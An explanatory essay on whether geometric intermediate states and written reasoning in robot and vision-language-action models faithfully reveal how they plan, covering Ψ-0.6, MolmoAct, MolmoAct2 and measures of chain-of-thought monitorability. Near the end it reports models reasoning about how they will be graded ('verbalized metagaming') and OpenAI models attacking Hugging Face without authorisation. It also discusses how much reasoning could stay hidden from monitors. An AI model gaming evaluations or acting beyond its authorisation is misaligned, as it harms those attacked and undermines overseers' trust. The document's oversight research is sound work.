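# Do physical and geometric intermediate states show how a foundation model plans?

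## What an intermediate state is, and what it means to inspect a plan

An intermediate state is anything that an AI model produces between its input and its answer or action, and that its later steps can read. The best-known example is chain-of-thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Some models that deal with the physical world also produce geometric states, whose physical meaning the designers fixed in advance. For instance, before a robot arm moves, its model may produce a map of the distances in the scene, a path for the hand, or a picture of how the scene will look afterwards.

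Developers give two reasons for building models this way. The extra step may make the model better at its task, and it may let people see the plan before the machine carries it out. The second reason is contested. When a robot draws a line to a cup and then reaches along it, the line may well be the plan, as an observer would naturally assume. But the model may also have computed the movement without using the line, even though the two match. Researchers have raised the same doubt about written reasoning for years.

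### The models and the states they display

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that can be adapted to a wide range of tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes images and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink" and outputs actions for a robot or vehicle. Under the definition in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a VLA must generate the control commands itself, so a system that only selects from ready-made skills does not qualify.

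A world model predicts how a scene will change, often given an action, but doesn't control anything on its own. Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *From World Models to World Action Models*, distinguish it from a world-action model, which is a robot policy that couples its choice of action with a prediction of what the robot will see. A policy is the part of a system that turns observations into actions. An ordinary vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs only the action.

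The main geometric states are these:

| State | What it contains | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map | A distance from the camera for every pixel | A picture whose shading runs from near to far |
| Camera pose | The camera's position and the direction it faces | A few numbers, or a small camera drawn in a 3D view |
| Optical flow | The apparent motion of each part of the image between two frames | A field of arrows or colours |
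| Point track | The position of one physical point in every frame | A dot that stays on the cup's handle as the cup moves |
| Waypoint path | A short series of positions for the hand or vehicle to pass through | A line drawn over the camera image or a map |
| Predicted frame | An image of the scene at a later moment | Something like a photograph of the future |

Some intermediate states have exact definitions. *VGGT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that recovers the geometry of a scene from ordinary images. The network's depth map assigns one positive number to each pixel, and its description of a camera takes nine numbers: four for rotation, three for position and two for the field of view. A depth map leaves little room for the vagueness of a sentence like "the cup is fairly close."

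Only some of the entries in the table are plans. A depth map usually describes the scene as it is now, so it is closer to a premise, while a waypoint path describes what is supposed to happen next. Optical flow can be either, depending on whether the model measures it between two past frames or predicts it for a future one. *Ψ-0.6* (Aw, Kotar and colleagues, 2026) points out that camera pose can be an estimate, a command to draw the scene from a new angle, or a step on the way to an answer. In practice, inspecting a plan therefore means checking both what the model takes the scene to be and what the model is about to do.

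### The factorisation and the bypass

Write o for the observation (the camera images, and usually the instruction too), z for the intermediate state and a for the action. A model that produces the state first and the action second has this form:

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z, o)

The left side is the probability of a particular state and action together, given what the model observes. The first factor on the right is the probability that the model produces that state from the observation. The second is the probability that it then takes that action, given both the state and the observation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to describe driving models that reason in text, and it also applies when z is a depth map.

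The last factor includes o, so the action can still depend on the observation through a direct route, called the bypass, that skips the state.

The formula does not imply that the state affects the action. It is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any two quantities. It holds even if a model produces a state, such as a depth map, and then produces an action without using that state, so that p(a | z, o) = p(a | o).

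A stricter design closes the bypass:

p(a, z | o) = p(z | o) p(a | z)

Here the observation can affect the action only through the state. Foutter and colleagues, whose version chains several reasoning steps, treat this as the ideal for a faithful model. By their standard, if a car's reasoning ends in "lane keeping" and somebody overwrites this with "turn right", the car must turn right, and the camera image must not be able to restore the original decision through another channel.

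Working systems commonly have the looser form. *MolmoAct* (Lee, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that produces a depth map and a short path before each action, and the formula for the action includes the original image alongside both. Zhang and colleagues describe a family of world-action models called "imagine-then-execute", in which one network predicts future frames and another converts them into movements. The second network also receives the current camera image.

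There are good engineering reasons to let information bypass the displayed state. A path drawn as a few dots on a picture doesn't specify how hard to grip. If actions depended only on the displayed state, designers would have to include everything the hand needs, and whatever they left out would be lost. So a bypass is not a sign of bad design or concealment. But it does mean that we can't tell from the formula how much of the decision goes through the state, and this varies enormously between models. In the tests reported in *CausalDriveBench* (2026), driving models given contradictory rationales produced nearly identical trajectories as long as they had either vision or the car's own motion history. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's reasoning with an incorrect trace while keeping the images the same, and its navigation score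 (F1, which combines precision and recall) fell from 72.14% to 11.84%.

### Legible, true, functional, faithful

People who call an intermediate state "interpretable" may mean any of four properties, and a state can have one without the others.

A state is legible if a person can follow it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades the legibility of written reasoning from 0 to 4, and notes that text can be perfectly legible but still be confused or give no clue to the final answer. Five reasoning models all scored above 97% of the maximum on hard problems, so legibility is the easy property to achieve in text. Geometric states vary in how legible they are. Anyone can read a line drawn on a photograph, but reading a field of optical flow takes some practice, and a person can't read the codes in which a network stores a depth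 map until a decoder turns them into a picture.

A state is true of the world if it matches the scene. We can check a depth map by measuring the scene with a tape measure or laser scanner. A proposed path describes motion that hasn't happened yet, so there is nothing yet for it to match. We can check beforehand whether the path is physically possible, and afterwards whether the hand followed it.

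A state is functional if it improves the result, which can happen even if the action doesn't use the state. Lin and colleagues trained models to output the action first and the explanation second. These models outperformed models with no written reasoning, even though each explanation came too late to affect the action it explained. Learning to explain seems to have improved the network during training. A depth map might help in the same way, by teaching the network about distance, even if the finished robot never uses the map.

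Faithfulness is the hardest property to assess. A state is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the result. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation.

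An explanation can help users without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the words in its input that supposedly led to its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users who trust its answers when the highlights look sensible will make better decisions with this system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

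Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs verification, and this applies fully to geometric states. Designers fix the meaning of a depth map in advance, but that does not show whether the action came from the map.

An account of a plan can be legible and true without being faithful. Foutter and colleagues describe a fallen tree that blocks a car's lane. The car's model outputs that the next lane is clear and that a dashed line permits crossing, and the car changes lanes. This account is legible and may be true, but it is faithful only if those facts produced the manoeuvre. In that case, the car would drive straight on if someone edited the tree out of the image. If it still changed lanes, something else caused the manoeuvre.

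A state can also be false but faithful. Suppose a depth map places a glass 10 cm too far away, and the robot knocks the glass over because it relied on the map. This wrong map is more useful to an engineer than a correct one that the robot ignored. Aw and colleagues hope that people will inspect geometric states to diagnose errors. This requires faithfulness, because a mistake in the map explains a mistake in the movement only if the robot used the map to plan the movement.

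Faithfulness comes in degrees, and researchers disagree about how much a faithful account may leave out. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that written rationales can mislead and are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretation. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that one popular test confuses unfaithful accounts with incomplete ones. Any short text has to compress a computation that is spread across a whole network. This reply seems partly right, since it would be unreasonable to demand that five dots on an image record everything a robot computed. But an account that leaves out the factor that determined the decision can't be excused as merely incomplete.

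### Why agreement is not dependence

A toy policy shows how badly appearances can mislead. A robot hand moves along a straight rail to reach an object. The object's position is o, the robot displays a target z, and the hand goes to

a = 0.2z + 0.8o

The displayed target has a weight of 0.2, and the bypass has the other 0.8. Here are four runs, with positions in centimetres:

| Object (o) | Displayed target (z) | Hand (a) |
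|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 | 60 | 52 |
| 60 | 50 | 58 |

In the first two runs, the display is correct and the hand goes where the display shows. A person could watch a thousand runs like these and never see a difference between the two. In the third run, somebody moves the displayed target by 10 cm and leaves the object in place, and the hand moves by only 2 cm. In the fourth, the object moves by 10 cm while the displayed target stays in place, and the hand moves by 8 cm.

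Repeating the first two runs could not have revealed this. If the display has weight w, then a = wz + (1 − w)o, which equals o for any w when z = o. The record is therefore the same whether the display fully controls the hand or has no connection to it.

A mistake in the display is informative if, for example, the displayed target is 10 cm off and the hand is only 2 cm off. But the two errors can also have a common cause. If the network misjudges where the object is, and that misjudgement feeds both the displayed target and the hand, both will miss by the same amount and in the same direction, even if w is zero. An intervention separates these cases by changing the state, holding everything else fixed, and observing what follows. The formal measures of dependence that researchers use refine this measurement of how far the hand moves when the displayed target is moved.

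The same mistake is easy to make with real cars. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) observes that when a driving model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, the text implies both that the stated reason contributes to the manoeuvre and that the pedestrian is a relevant cause of the slowing. Evaluators typically grade the text against reference answers and the trajectory against a recorded drive. A model can score well on both even if neither implied claim is true.

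The toy policy's displayed target is legible and true, and it modestly influences the hand. But it isn't functional, because a policy with no display, a = o, would reach the object just as well.

### When reasoning comes first and is still post hoc

A post hoc explanation is one that a person or system gives for a decision already made. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) contrasts such explanations with transparency, which concerns how the model works. A post hoc explanation can be true, as when a chess player correctly remembers after a game why they made a move. It is a rationalisation if it is plausible but the decision came about in another way.

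With language models it looks as if one could rule this out by getting the order right. Lin and colleagues write out both possible orders, with v for the images, r for the reasoning and d for the decision (the text prompt, which enters every term, is omitted here):

Think, then act: p(r | v) p(d | r, v)

Decide, then explain: p(d | v) p(r | d, v)

When a model writes its answer before its reasoning, the reasoning is post hoc by construction. Reasoning written before the answer can also be post hoc, because the model processes its whole input before it writes the first word and could settle on an answer at that stage.

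This does happen. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied five small language models on four kinds of two-choice question. They recorded each network's internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began, and fitted a linear probe to predict the eventual answer from it. On most tasks the probe's AUC was above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they pushed the internal activity in the direction the probe had found, the answer often flipped, and the reasoning sometimes included false claims that supported the new answer. One model, steered towards the wrong answer to a sports question, wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

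Logical deduction was the exception. The probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88, and reasoning tended to raise accuracy more than it did on other tasks, so the model apparently worked out the answer while writing. Emmons and colleagues likewise argue that the text may be a rationalisation on an easy task, but that a hard enough task forces the model to work in its text. The probe study used small models and simple questions, so the 0.9 shouldn't be assumed to hold for a robot. The study does show that reasoning can be post hoc even when all of it comes before the answer.

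A model can form an answer in advance and still change it. Cox and colleagues also replaced the models' reasoning with misleading text. On questions about historical anachronisms, where the models mostly had little need for reasoning, all five models changed their answers more than half the time. The collapse in navigation that Lin and colleagues found therefore shows that the text can redirect the decision, but not that the decision originally came from the text. Lin and colleagues do not claim that the text is its only source.

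This also applies to intermediate states other than text. A robot's network has processed the whole image before it outputs the first point of a path, and it may already have chosen the grasp that the path then illustrates. Even a perfect match between the path, the scene and the robot's movement would not rule that out, because a policy can produce a completely consistent trace while it computes the action through a pathway that bypasses the trace. Foutter and colleagues make this point about text, but it holds for any intermediate state.

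## The case for planning through depth, motion and drawn paths

Developers who favour geometric states argue that a robot that plans in sentences has to leave out much of the plan. An instruction to move an arm a little to the left and then down to the cup doesn't specify how far "a little" is or where on the cup the motion should end. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *MolmoAct Action Reasoning Models that can Reason in Space*, point out that language is ambiguous about magnitudes, scales and endpoints, and that putting a three-dimensional trajectory into words often loses much of its spatial and timing information.

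Geometric states have units, so an output such as "the camera turned 90 degrees" has a clear meaning even if the number is wrong. Different states of one scene also have to agree with each other, so we can check them against each other without human labels.

Aw and colleagues give three arguments for reasoning through physical and geometric intermediate states. The first is that a depth map can help even though the video it is derived from already contains all its information, just as writing out the steps helps solve a mathematical problem that already contains everything needed for its solution. The second is that a depth map or flow field discards colour and texture but keeps layout and motion, which may let a model learn more from limited data.

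The third reason is that people can inspect geometric states. Some models reason by generating whole pictures, which anyone can look at but which must include every visible detail, whether or not it matters. Others reason in latent vectors, long lists of numbers inside the network that are compact but very hard to read. Aw and colleagues place geometric states between the two. A camera movement, for example, takes a few numbers, and a person can understand them.

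If a state has a public meaning, a person can also write it. A user can type in a camera position instead of letting the model estimate one, or draw the path a robot's hand should take. People who hold this view value a plan that users can correct more than one that users can only watch.

The case is attractive, but most of it is about legibility. Evidence on faithfulness has to come from how these models work and what their developers measured.

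### How Ψ-0.6 reasons in several media

Ψ-0.6, which Aw and colleagues at Stanford presented in October 2026, takes the idea further than most. It is a single transformer with about eight billion parameters. A transformer is a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, called a token, from the tokens before it. Tokens in a chatbot are pieces of words, but in Ψ-0.6 they can also stand for parts of an image, depths, optical flow, camera poses or point tracks. One network therefore does work that developers usually divide among several.

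Each state must become tokens before it can enter a sequence. Small separate networks cut each image, depth map or flow field into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and replace each patch with codes from a fixed set. Each image patch takes four codes, and each depth or flow patch takes two. A pointer token before each patch records its kind of state, position and time. A camera pose takes eight whole numbers: two for the field of view and three for rotation, all in degrees, and three for translation, in centimetres.

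A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 256 patches and takes 1,024 codes, while the camera movement that leads to it takes eight numbers. A person can also read the pose directly, but the depth codes need a decoder.

The model then learns to predict some of these elements from others. A prompt lists what it receives and what it should produce, and different combinations amount to different tasks:

| Given | Requested | Task |
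|---|---|---|
| An image and a camera movement | A second image | Draw the scene from a new viewpoint |
| Two images | A camera movement | Estimate how the camera moved |
| An image and a flow field | A second image | Predict the scene after something moves |
| Two images | A flow field | Measure what moved |

Ψ-0.6 can use each output as input to its next prediction. If asked whether sliding a box half a metre to the right would hide a cup, it can turn the move into a flow field, generate a picture of the resulting scene, and answer from that picture. Aw and colleagues call such a sequence a stream of thought. The pointer tokens also allow fairly fine edits. If a user moves a patch from the top of a drinks can downwards and keeps the base fixed, the model interprets this as crushing the can. If the user moves the patch upwards without fixing the base, the model interprets this as lifting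 it.

Ψ-0.6 was trained on depths and camera poses estimated by a network called Depth Anything 3 and on flow estimated by another called AllTracker, so their mistakes became part of what it learned to reproduce. The depth codes record where a point falls within the range of depths in one clip, so a decoder needs that range to convert them into distances.

In the last step, reinforcement learning teaches the model which states to use. Reinforcement learning strengthens outputs that earn a reward. Here the model sees a video and a question and outputs a short notation that requests, for example, depth in the first frame and then camera motion and flow between two later frames. The training procedure adds those states to the video and the question, and an answer scorer measures how probable the correct answer has become. The reward is

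r(n) = ℓ(∅) − ℓ(n)

where n is the notation, ℓ(n) is the scorer's average loss on the correct answer when it has the requested states, and ℓ(∅) is its loss with the video alone. Loss is lower when the correct answer is more probable, so a notation earns a positive reward if its states help. For each question the procedure samples 16 notations and strengthens those that do better than the average of the 16.

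Aw and colleagues describe this as optimising the selection, generation and use of states together. The procedure in their appendix is narrower. The reward adjusts only the probabilities of the tokens in the notation, so it trains the model to choose states but does not directly train it to draw them better. The reward also does not depend on whether a state is accurate, so a wrong depth map that happened to make the correct answer more probable would receive as much reward as a right one.

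### What the results for Ψ-0.6 support

The best evidence that geometric states can be functional comes from MindCube, a benchmark of questions about several photographs of one scene, often taken 90 degrees apart. A typical question asks what somebody would see after turning left. When Ψ-0.6 answered directly, without training on the benchmark, it scored between 49.7% and 51.3%, depending on whether it received only images or also depth or camera information. Aw and colleagues then had the model first infer the camera poses, then select the photograph that faced the requested way, and finally read the answer from that photograph. Accuracy rose to 57.7%.

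In this design, the pose determines which photograph the model uses to answer. If the pose were wrong by 90 degrees, the model would presumably look at the wrong wall. That is a better reason to believe the answer depends on the pose than a depth map displayed beside an answer would be for believing it depends on depth. However, the researchers prescribed the procedure, so the result is better evidence that a good procedure helps than of how the model plans on its own.

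Other models reach similar scores without displaying any geometry. *MolmoAct2 Action Reasoning Models for Real-World Deployment* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.0% on MindCube for Molmo2-ER, a vision-language model about half the size of Ψ-0.6 that has no depth or pose tokens. The two teams may not have used the same subset of questions, so the near-tie is only weak evidence that a model can reach about this score by training on spatial questions.

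After training on MindCube itself, Ψ-0.6 scored 68.7% with images alone and 76.3% with camera poses added. A rival system, GeoThinker, scored 83.0%. Ψ-0.6 wrote no reasoning text before answering in either test, so the 7.6-point gain came with the camera poses.

FlowBench tests whether a model can predict a motion that nobody has carried out. Each item gives an image and an instruction to move one object by a stated distance, and the model must predict the resulting flow field. Only about 0.6% of the pixels move, so a model that predicted no motion at all would be right for almost every pixel. The benchmark therefore scores only the moving pixels. It divides each one's error by its true displacement and counts the prediction as correct if the average is at most 40%, so if an object moves 100 pixels, the prediction can be off by 40 pixels on average.

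Ψ-0.6 was correct by this standard in 56.4% of 622 cases, compared with 16.4% for the best image-editing model. A modular pipeline that combined an object detector, a segmentation network and a depth estimator was correct in 50.8%, even though it also received the camera's optical parameters. The pipeline was more accurate on direction, with an average error of 1.4 degrees compared with 8.1 for Ψ-0.6.

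Ψ-0.6 reached its best score only with two added techniques. Aw and colleagues had it generate first the patches most likely to move, and they amplified the instruction's influence on each prediction. Without these techniques it scored 31.8%, and in more than a quarter of cases it predicted no motion. Even with them, it was wrong in more than 40% of cases by a fairly generous criterion. A predicted flow field can be easy to read and still show a motion that the scene would not produce.

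FlowBench also includes questions about the result of each move, such as whether the object would touch a wall or block the view of a chair. Drawing the motion ought to help most with these questions. After training on the benchmark, Ψ-0.6 answered 73.1% correctly in simulated scenes, up from 24.5%, with chance at 35.8%. Qwen3-VL-8B, an ordinary vision-language model that received the same training, answered 76.3% correctly. On images from real robots, which neither model had trained on, Ψ-0.6 scored 51.4% and Qwen scored 59.6%.

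In the simulated scenes, Ψ-0.6 beat Qwen on occlusion, by 77.5% to 72.5%, and it makes sense that a picture of the moved object would help a model judge what it hides. On contact between objects, Ψ-0.6 was behind by 19 points. Overall, Ψ-0.6 was the strongest model at predicting motion, but it answered questions about motion slightly less well than Qwen, which draws no flow. Either Ψ-0.6 makes poor use of its own predictions, or Qwen does something equivalent internally, or these questions don't need a drawn motion. We can't tell which from the scores, but they do show that an explicit flow field isn't necessary for good performance here.

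Learning to select states modestly improved accuracy over answering from the video alone. The relative gains were 5.6% on held-out examples from the training datasets and 9.0% on four benchmarks not used in training. A relative gain of 9.0% would raise an accuracy of 50% to 54.5%. The gains on new benchmarks are encouraging because they suggest that the model learned something general about which states are useful.

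The model's choices are sometimes informative in themselves. For questions about repeated actions, it often requested a series of flow fields, and for questions about a moving observer, it could combine depth with camera motion. These choices are sensible, and a person can see them before the answer arrives. They record which evidence the model requested, which an answer alone doesn't show. Aw and colleagues describe the selections as interpretable "in some cases".

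The Ψ-0.6 paper doesn't show that the answer scorer uses the selected states. The scorer always sees the video as well, so it could ignore the states and rely on the video alone. The natural test would be to swap in a wrong state, such as a flow field from another video, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports such a test. Without it, we can't say how much of the gain comes from the content of the states and how much from something else, such as the additional computation that extra tokens allow.

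The selection experiments also concern question answering. Ψ-0.6 does not output robot actions, and Aw and colleagues name control as their next step. They propose, among other things, training a second network to convert predicted flow or point tracks into joint movements. If that network received the predicted motion and nothing else about the scene, it could not bypass the flow field, which would then be a plan in a much stronger sense.

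### MolmoAct and its five-point path

MolmoAct, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, is the earlier design, and it does control robots. Its developers started from a vision-language model called Molmo and taught it to produce three things in order before each movement: a depth map, a path for the gripper and the action itself. Lee and colleagues write the sequence as

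p(d, τ, a | I, T) = p(d | I, T) p(τ | I, T, d) p(a | I, T, d, τ)

where I is the image, T is the instruction, d is the depth map, τ is the path and a is the action. The I and T in the last factor are the bypass.

The depth map is very coarse. The model divides the image into a ten-by-ten grid and outputs one token per cell, chosen from a learned codebook of 128 typical depth patterns. Each token takes seven bits, so the whole map holds at most 700 bits, about as much as 88 characters of plain text. The uncompressed colour image of 320 by 320 pixels holds roughly 3,500 times as much. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that delicate manipulation would need a finer map.

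The path has at most five points. The first marks where the gripper is now, and the others mark where it should be at later moments up to the end of the task. Each point is a pair of image coordinates between 0 and 255, with no depth. Finally, the model outputs the action, rounding each dimension of the movement (such as a shift to the left or a turn of the wrist) to one of 256 levels.

How Lee and colleagues made the training labels affects what the path can show. They took recordings of people operating robots and used Molmo to mark the gripper's position in every frame. They kept the current point, the final point and up to three in between. The path label was therefore the gripper's recorded route, and the action label was the movement from the same recording.

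So the path and the action agree in the training data, and a model that learned to predict each separately from the image would still produce matching pairs. As with the toy policy, the match isn't evidence that the robot used the path it drew.

MolmoAct did well for its time as a robot policy. It completed 86.6% of tasks on LIBERO, a suite of simulated manipulation tasks, and 77.2% of the long ones, compared with 70.9% for the next best model. After a small amount of training on real robot arms, it got 10 percentage points further through its tasks than π0-FAST, a strong competing model, when using one arm, and 22.7 points further when using two. These comparisons are between whole systems with different training data and base models, so we can't use them to measure how much the depth map or the path contributed.

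Lee and colleagues also asked people to judge the paths. Ten participants wrote 87 instructions for 30 photographs, and others compared the lines that several models drew in response, without knowing which model had drawn each one. Over more than 1,000 votes, the voters preferred MolmoAct's lines to those of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and HAMSTER, a model trained specifically to draw such paths. This is good evidence that the lines are sensible. It measures what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, since the voters could not know whether a robot's action would depend on the line.

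### What steering with a drawn line shows

MolmoAct's most persuasive demonstration is its steering test, in which a person draws a line and the robot follows it. The researchers put a clean bowl and a dirty bowl on a table and gave an ambiguous instruction such as "pick up the bowl". Once the robot set off towards one bowl, a user tried to redirect it to the other, either by sketching a path on the camera image or by rewording the instruction.

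Sketching scored 75%, which was 33 percentage points above rewording. Rewording scored 29 points higher with MolmoAct than with π0-FAST. Lee and colleagues call the 75% a success rate, but it is an average score over 15 trials of one task, with partial credit: 0.5 for moving towards the correct bowl, 0.85 for grasping it and 1 for lifting it. It therefore doesn't mean that the robot lifted the correct bowl in 75% of trials.

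It would be natural to conclude that the user edited the robot's plan and the robot obeyed the edited plan. Lee and colleagues encourage this reading when they describe the paths as "editable trajectory traces". But the mechanism is different. The interface draws the user's line onto the camera image, and the model then outputs an action from the marked image:

p(a | I⁺, T)

Here I⁺ is the image with the line drawn on it, and the terms d and τ are gone. In this mode the model produces no depth map or path of its own, so there are no path tokens to edit.

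The model can do this because its developers trained it to. They added many training examples in which the recorded path was already drawn on the image and the model had to output only the action. For the bowl task, they also recorded extra demonstrations in which the arm took unusual routes to the bowl, so that the model would see many different paths and the matching movements.

The result shows that the policy can follow a line drawn on its input image. When the image is unmarked, the policy writes its own path as tokens, and the result doesn't show that these tokens cause its action. The two cases use different inputs and different training examples, and a model could follow drawn lines very well while ignoring its own path tokens. Testing whether the tokens cause the action would require changing them while keeping the image the same.

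In an appendix, Lee and colleagues write that steering with a line doesn't use the model's ability to reason in space, and they report that the robot struggles with more complicated tasks in this mode. The robot also drifts towards or away from the camera, because a line on a flat image doesn't specify depth. They suggest that the model's predicted depth tokens could make the line three-dimensional, but leave this to future work.

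Steering is still just as useful. Someone who wants the other bowl can point to it far more reliably than they can describe it, which supports the claim that geometry is a good way to instruct a robot. But the steering test doesn't show whether the robot's own geometry accurately explains its decisions.

### What MolmoAct2-Think kept and dropped

Fang and colleagues, including several of MolmoAct's developers, released its successor in May 2026. The standard version, MolmoAct2, outputs actions without displaying any geometric state. A variant, MolmoAct2-Think, first produces a depth map, using the same grid of 100 cells and 128 codes as MolmoAct, but the description of its pipeline includes no path tokens. A person can therefore inspect the model's estimate of the current scene, but not a path, which was the part of MolmoAct that most resembled a plan.

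The developers also changed how the model produces the map. Most of a scene stays still from one moment to the next, so predicting all 100 cells every time is wasteful. MolmoAct2-Think compares each patch of the new image with the same patch in the previous one, predicts a new depth code only where the two differ noticeably, and reuses the old code elsewhere. This can complicate diagnosing errors, because if the model misjudges the depth of a cell, the mistake stays in the map and the model keeps using it until that part of the image visibly changes.

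A separate component, the action expert, turns all this into movement. It draws on the internal activity of every layer of the main network, including the parts that represent the image, the instruction and the robot's current position, as well as the parts that represent the depth map. The bypass is therefore wide. In the final stage of training, Fang and colleagues added a gate to each layer that controls how strongly the action expert takes in the depth map:

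g = σ(w · c + b)

Here c summarises everything in that layer except the depth map, w and b are learned, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The gate multiplies only the depth signals. Training starts with b = −4, which gives a value of about 0.02 when the other term is zero. The depth map therefore has almost no effect on the action expert at first, and training adjusts how much it has.

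The benefit was small. On LIBERO, MolmoAct2-Think succeeded in 98.1% of tasks and MolmoAct2 in 97.2%. Fang and colleagues argue that the improvement is real because the largest gain, 2.2 points, came on the long tasks, where MolmoAct2 had the most room to improve. This is reasonable, but the total difference is about 18 successes in 2,000 attempts. By a standard significance test, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time if the depth map made no difference. MolmoAct2 also beat the original MolmoAct by more than ten points without displaying a depth map or a path, although it had a better base model and far more data.

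The depth map also slows the model considerably. With all optimisations switched on, MolmoAct2 produced about 56 actions per second on one processor, and MolmoAct2-Think produced about 13. A developer who cares mainly about performance would have to weigh a gain of 0.9 percentage points against running more than four times as slowly. The case for using the map therefore depends a good deal on whether it helps people understand the robot.

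The training recipe makes that harder to assume. In half of the final-stage examples, the model had to act without producing a depth map. In the other half, the developers replaced 10% of the depth codes it received with random ones, so that it would learn to cope with its own mistakes. Removing the random codes and the gate lowered success from 98.1% to 97.65%, and also removing the examples without depth lowered it to 97.5%. These differences are tiny and could be noise, but Fang and colleagues conclude from them that depth helps most when the policy can also act well without it. Training for this is sensible when a robot's depth map is imperfect, but it means the policy learned to keep working when the map is wrong or absent. An error in the displayed map therefore need not be the cause of an error in the hand's movement.

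## The case for reading the model's written reasoning instead

A robot's depth map can show that it has located two bowls, but not why it reaches for one of them. It may have understood that its user wants a clean bowl, or it may have mistaken a dirty bowl for a clean one. The map and the robot's path would look the same in both cases. People who prefer written reasoning do so because a plan includes reasons, and a model can state them in text.

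### What text can state that geometry cannot

In written reasoning, a model can state a goal ("the user wants to serve soup"), a doubt ("this jar might be sugar") or a condition ("if the drawer is locked, ask for help"). It can also give a reason for rejecting an option. A model could draw the rejected option as a second path, but the drawing would not include that reason.

Some considerations that affect a model's plan have no location in the scene. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases where a model reasons in its text about how it will be graded or rewarded. A car could follow the same path whether it slowed down for a pedestrian or because its model predicted a test, and only the text could show the difference.

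Investigators have already relied on models' written reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face without authorisation. According to Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*). OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring written reasoning would probably have caught the activity if the system had been running (Davies and Bearman, 2026, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*).

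Text can express more of a plan than geometry can, although it is worse at describing distances and angles. But the written reasons may not be the ones that produced the plan. Davies and Bearman argue that the text is useful for oversight only if the model can't do complex reasoning without it, people can read it, and it matches the computation. The text from current models is mostly readable, so the dispute is about the other two conditions.

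### Opaque serial depth

The argument that some reasoning must be written down comes from how a Transformer works. It processes each token in a fixed number of layers, from first to last. Information can pass from earlier tokens to later ones, but a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model outputs a token and reads it as new input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps in a Transformer must pass through the written text at some point.

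*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes opaque serial depth as a measure of what counts as "sufficiently long". Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation that a model can carry out between one readable state and the next.

To calculate it, they treat the network as a circuit of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a simple function to one number. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps: add them in pairs, then add the two sums. In general, adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The depth of a circuit is the number of steps on its longest path, and the depth of a function f is

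Depth(f) = min over circuits C (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The minimum is over all circuits that compute f and whose size is at most polynomial in the network's parameter count. Without the size limit, a huge lookup table could replace almost any computation and make it look shallow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the steps in a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one for each neuron to multiply the input by a weight and one to apply a simple function. The second takes 4 steps, one to multiply each neuron's four inputs by weights, two to add the results, and one to apply the function. The output takes 3 steps, one to multiply and two to add, which brings the total to 9.

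For a real model, nobody can search through every possible circuit, so the researchers calculate the depth of one circuit that performs the model's computation, which gives an upper bound. For the smallest model they analysed, Gemma 3 1B, the bound is 4,370 + 8 log₂ T, where T is the length of the text in tokens. At the maximum length it is 4,490, and for the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, it is 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smaller model's bound, because each new token gives people another readable state.

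The bound counts steps of arithmetic, and a single human-sized thought might take hundreds of them. It also limits only what a model could do silently, so a low bound would rule out long hidden reasoning, but a high one would not show that any takes place.

The measure is most useful for comparing designs. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each layer's activity, T is the number of tokens, and K is the number of unreadable "thoughts".

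| Design | What the model passes along | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that writes text | Readable tokens | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Continuous latent reasoning | Vectors that the network feeds back to itself | L × K × (log T + log D) |
| Persistent unreadable memory | Stored internal activity, across many queries | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

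In continuous latent reasoning, the model feeds its last internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing words. If a model like Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 such steps, the bound would rise from 4,490 to roughly 4.5 million. The higher figure assumes that people can't read the vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this open, since researchers may be able to decode some of them into words.

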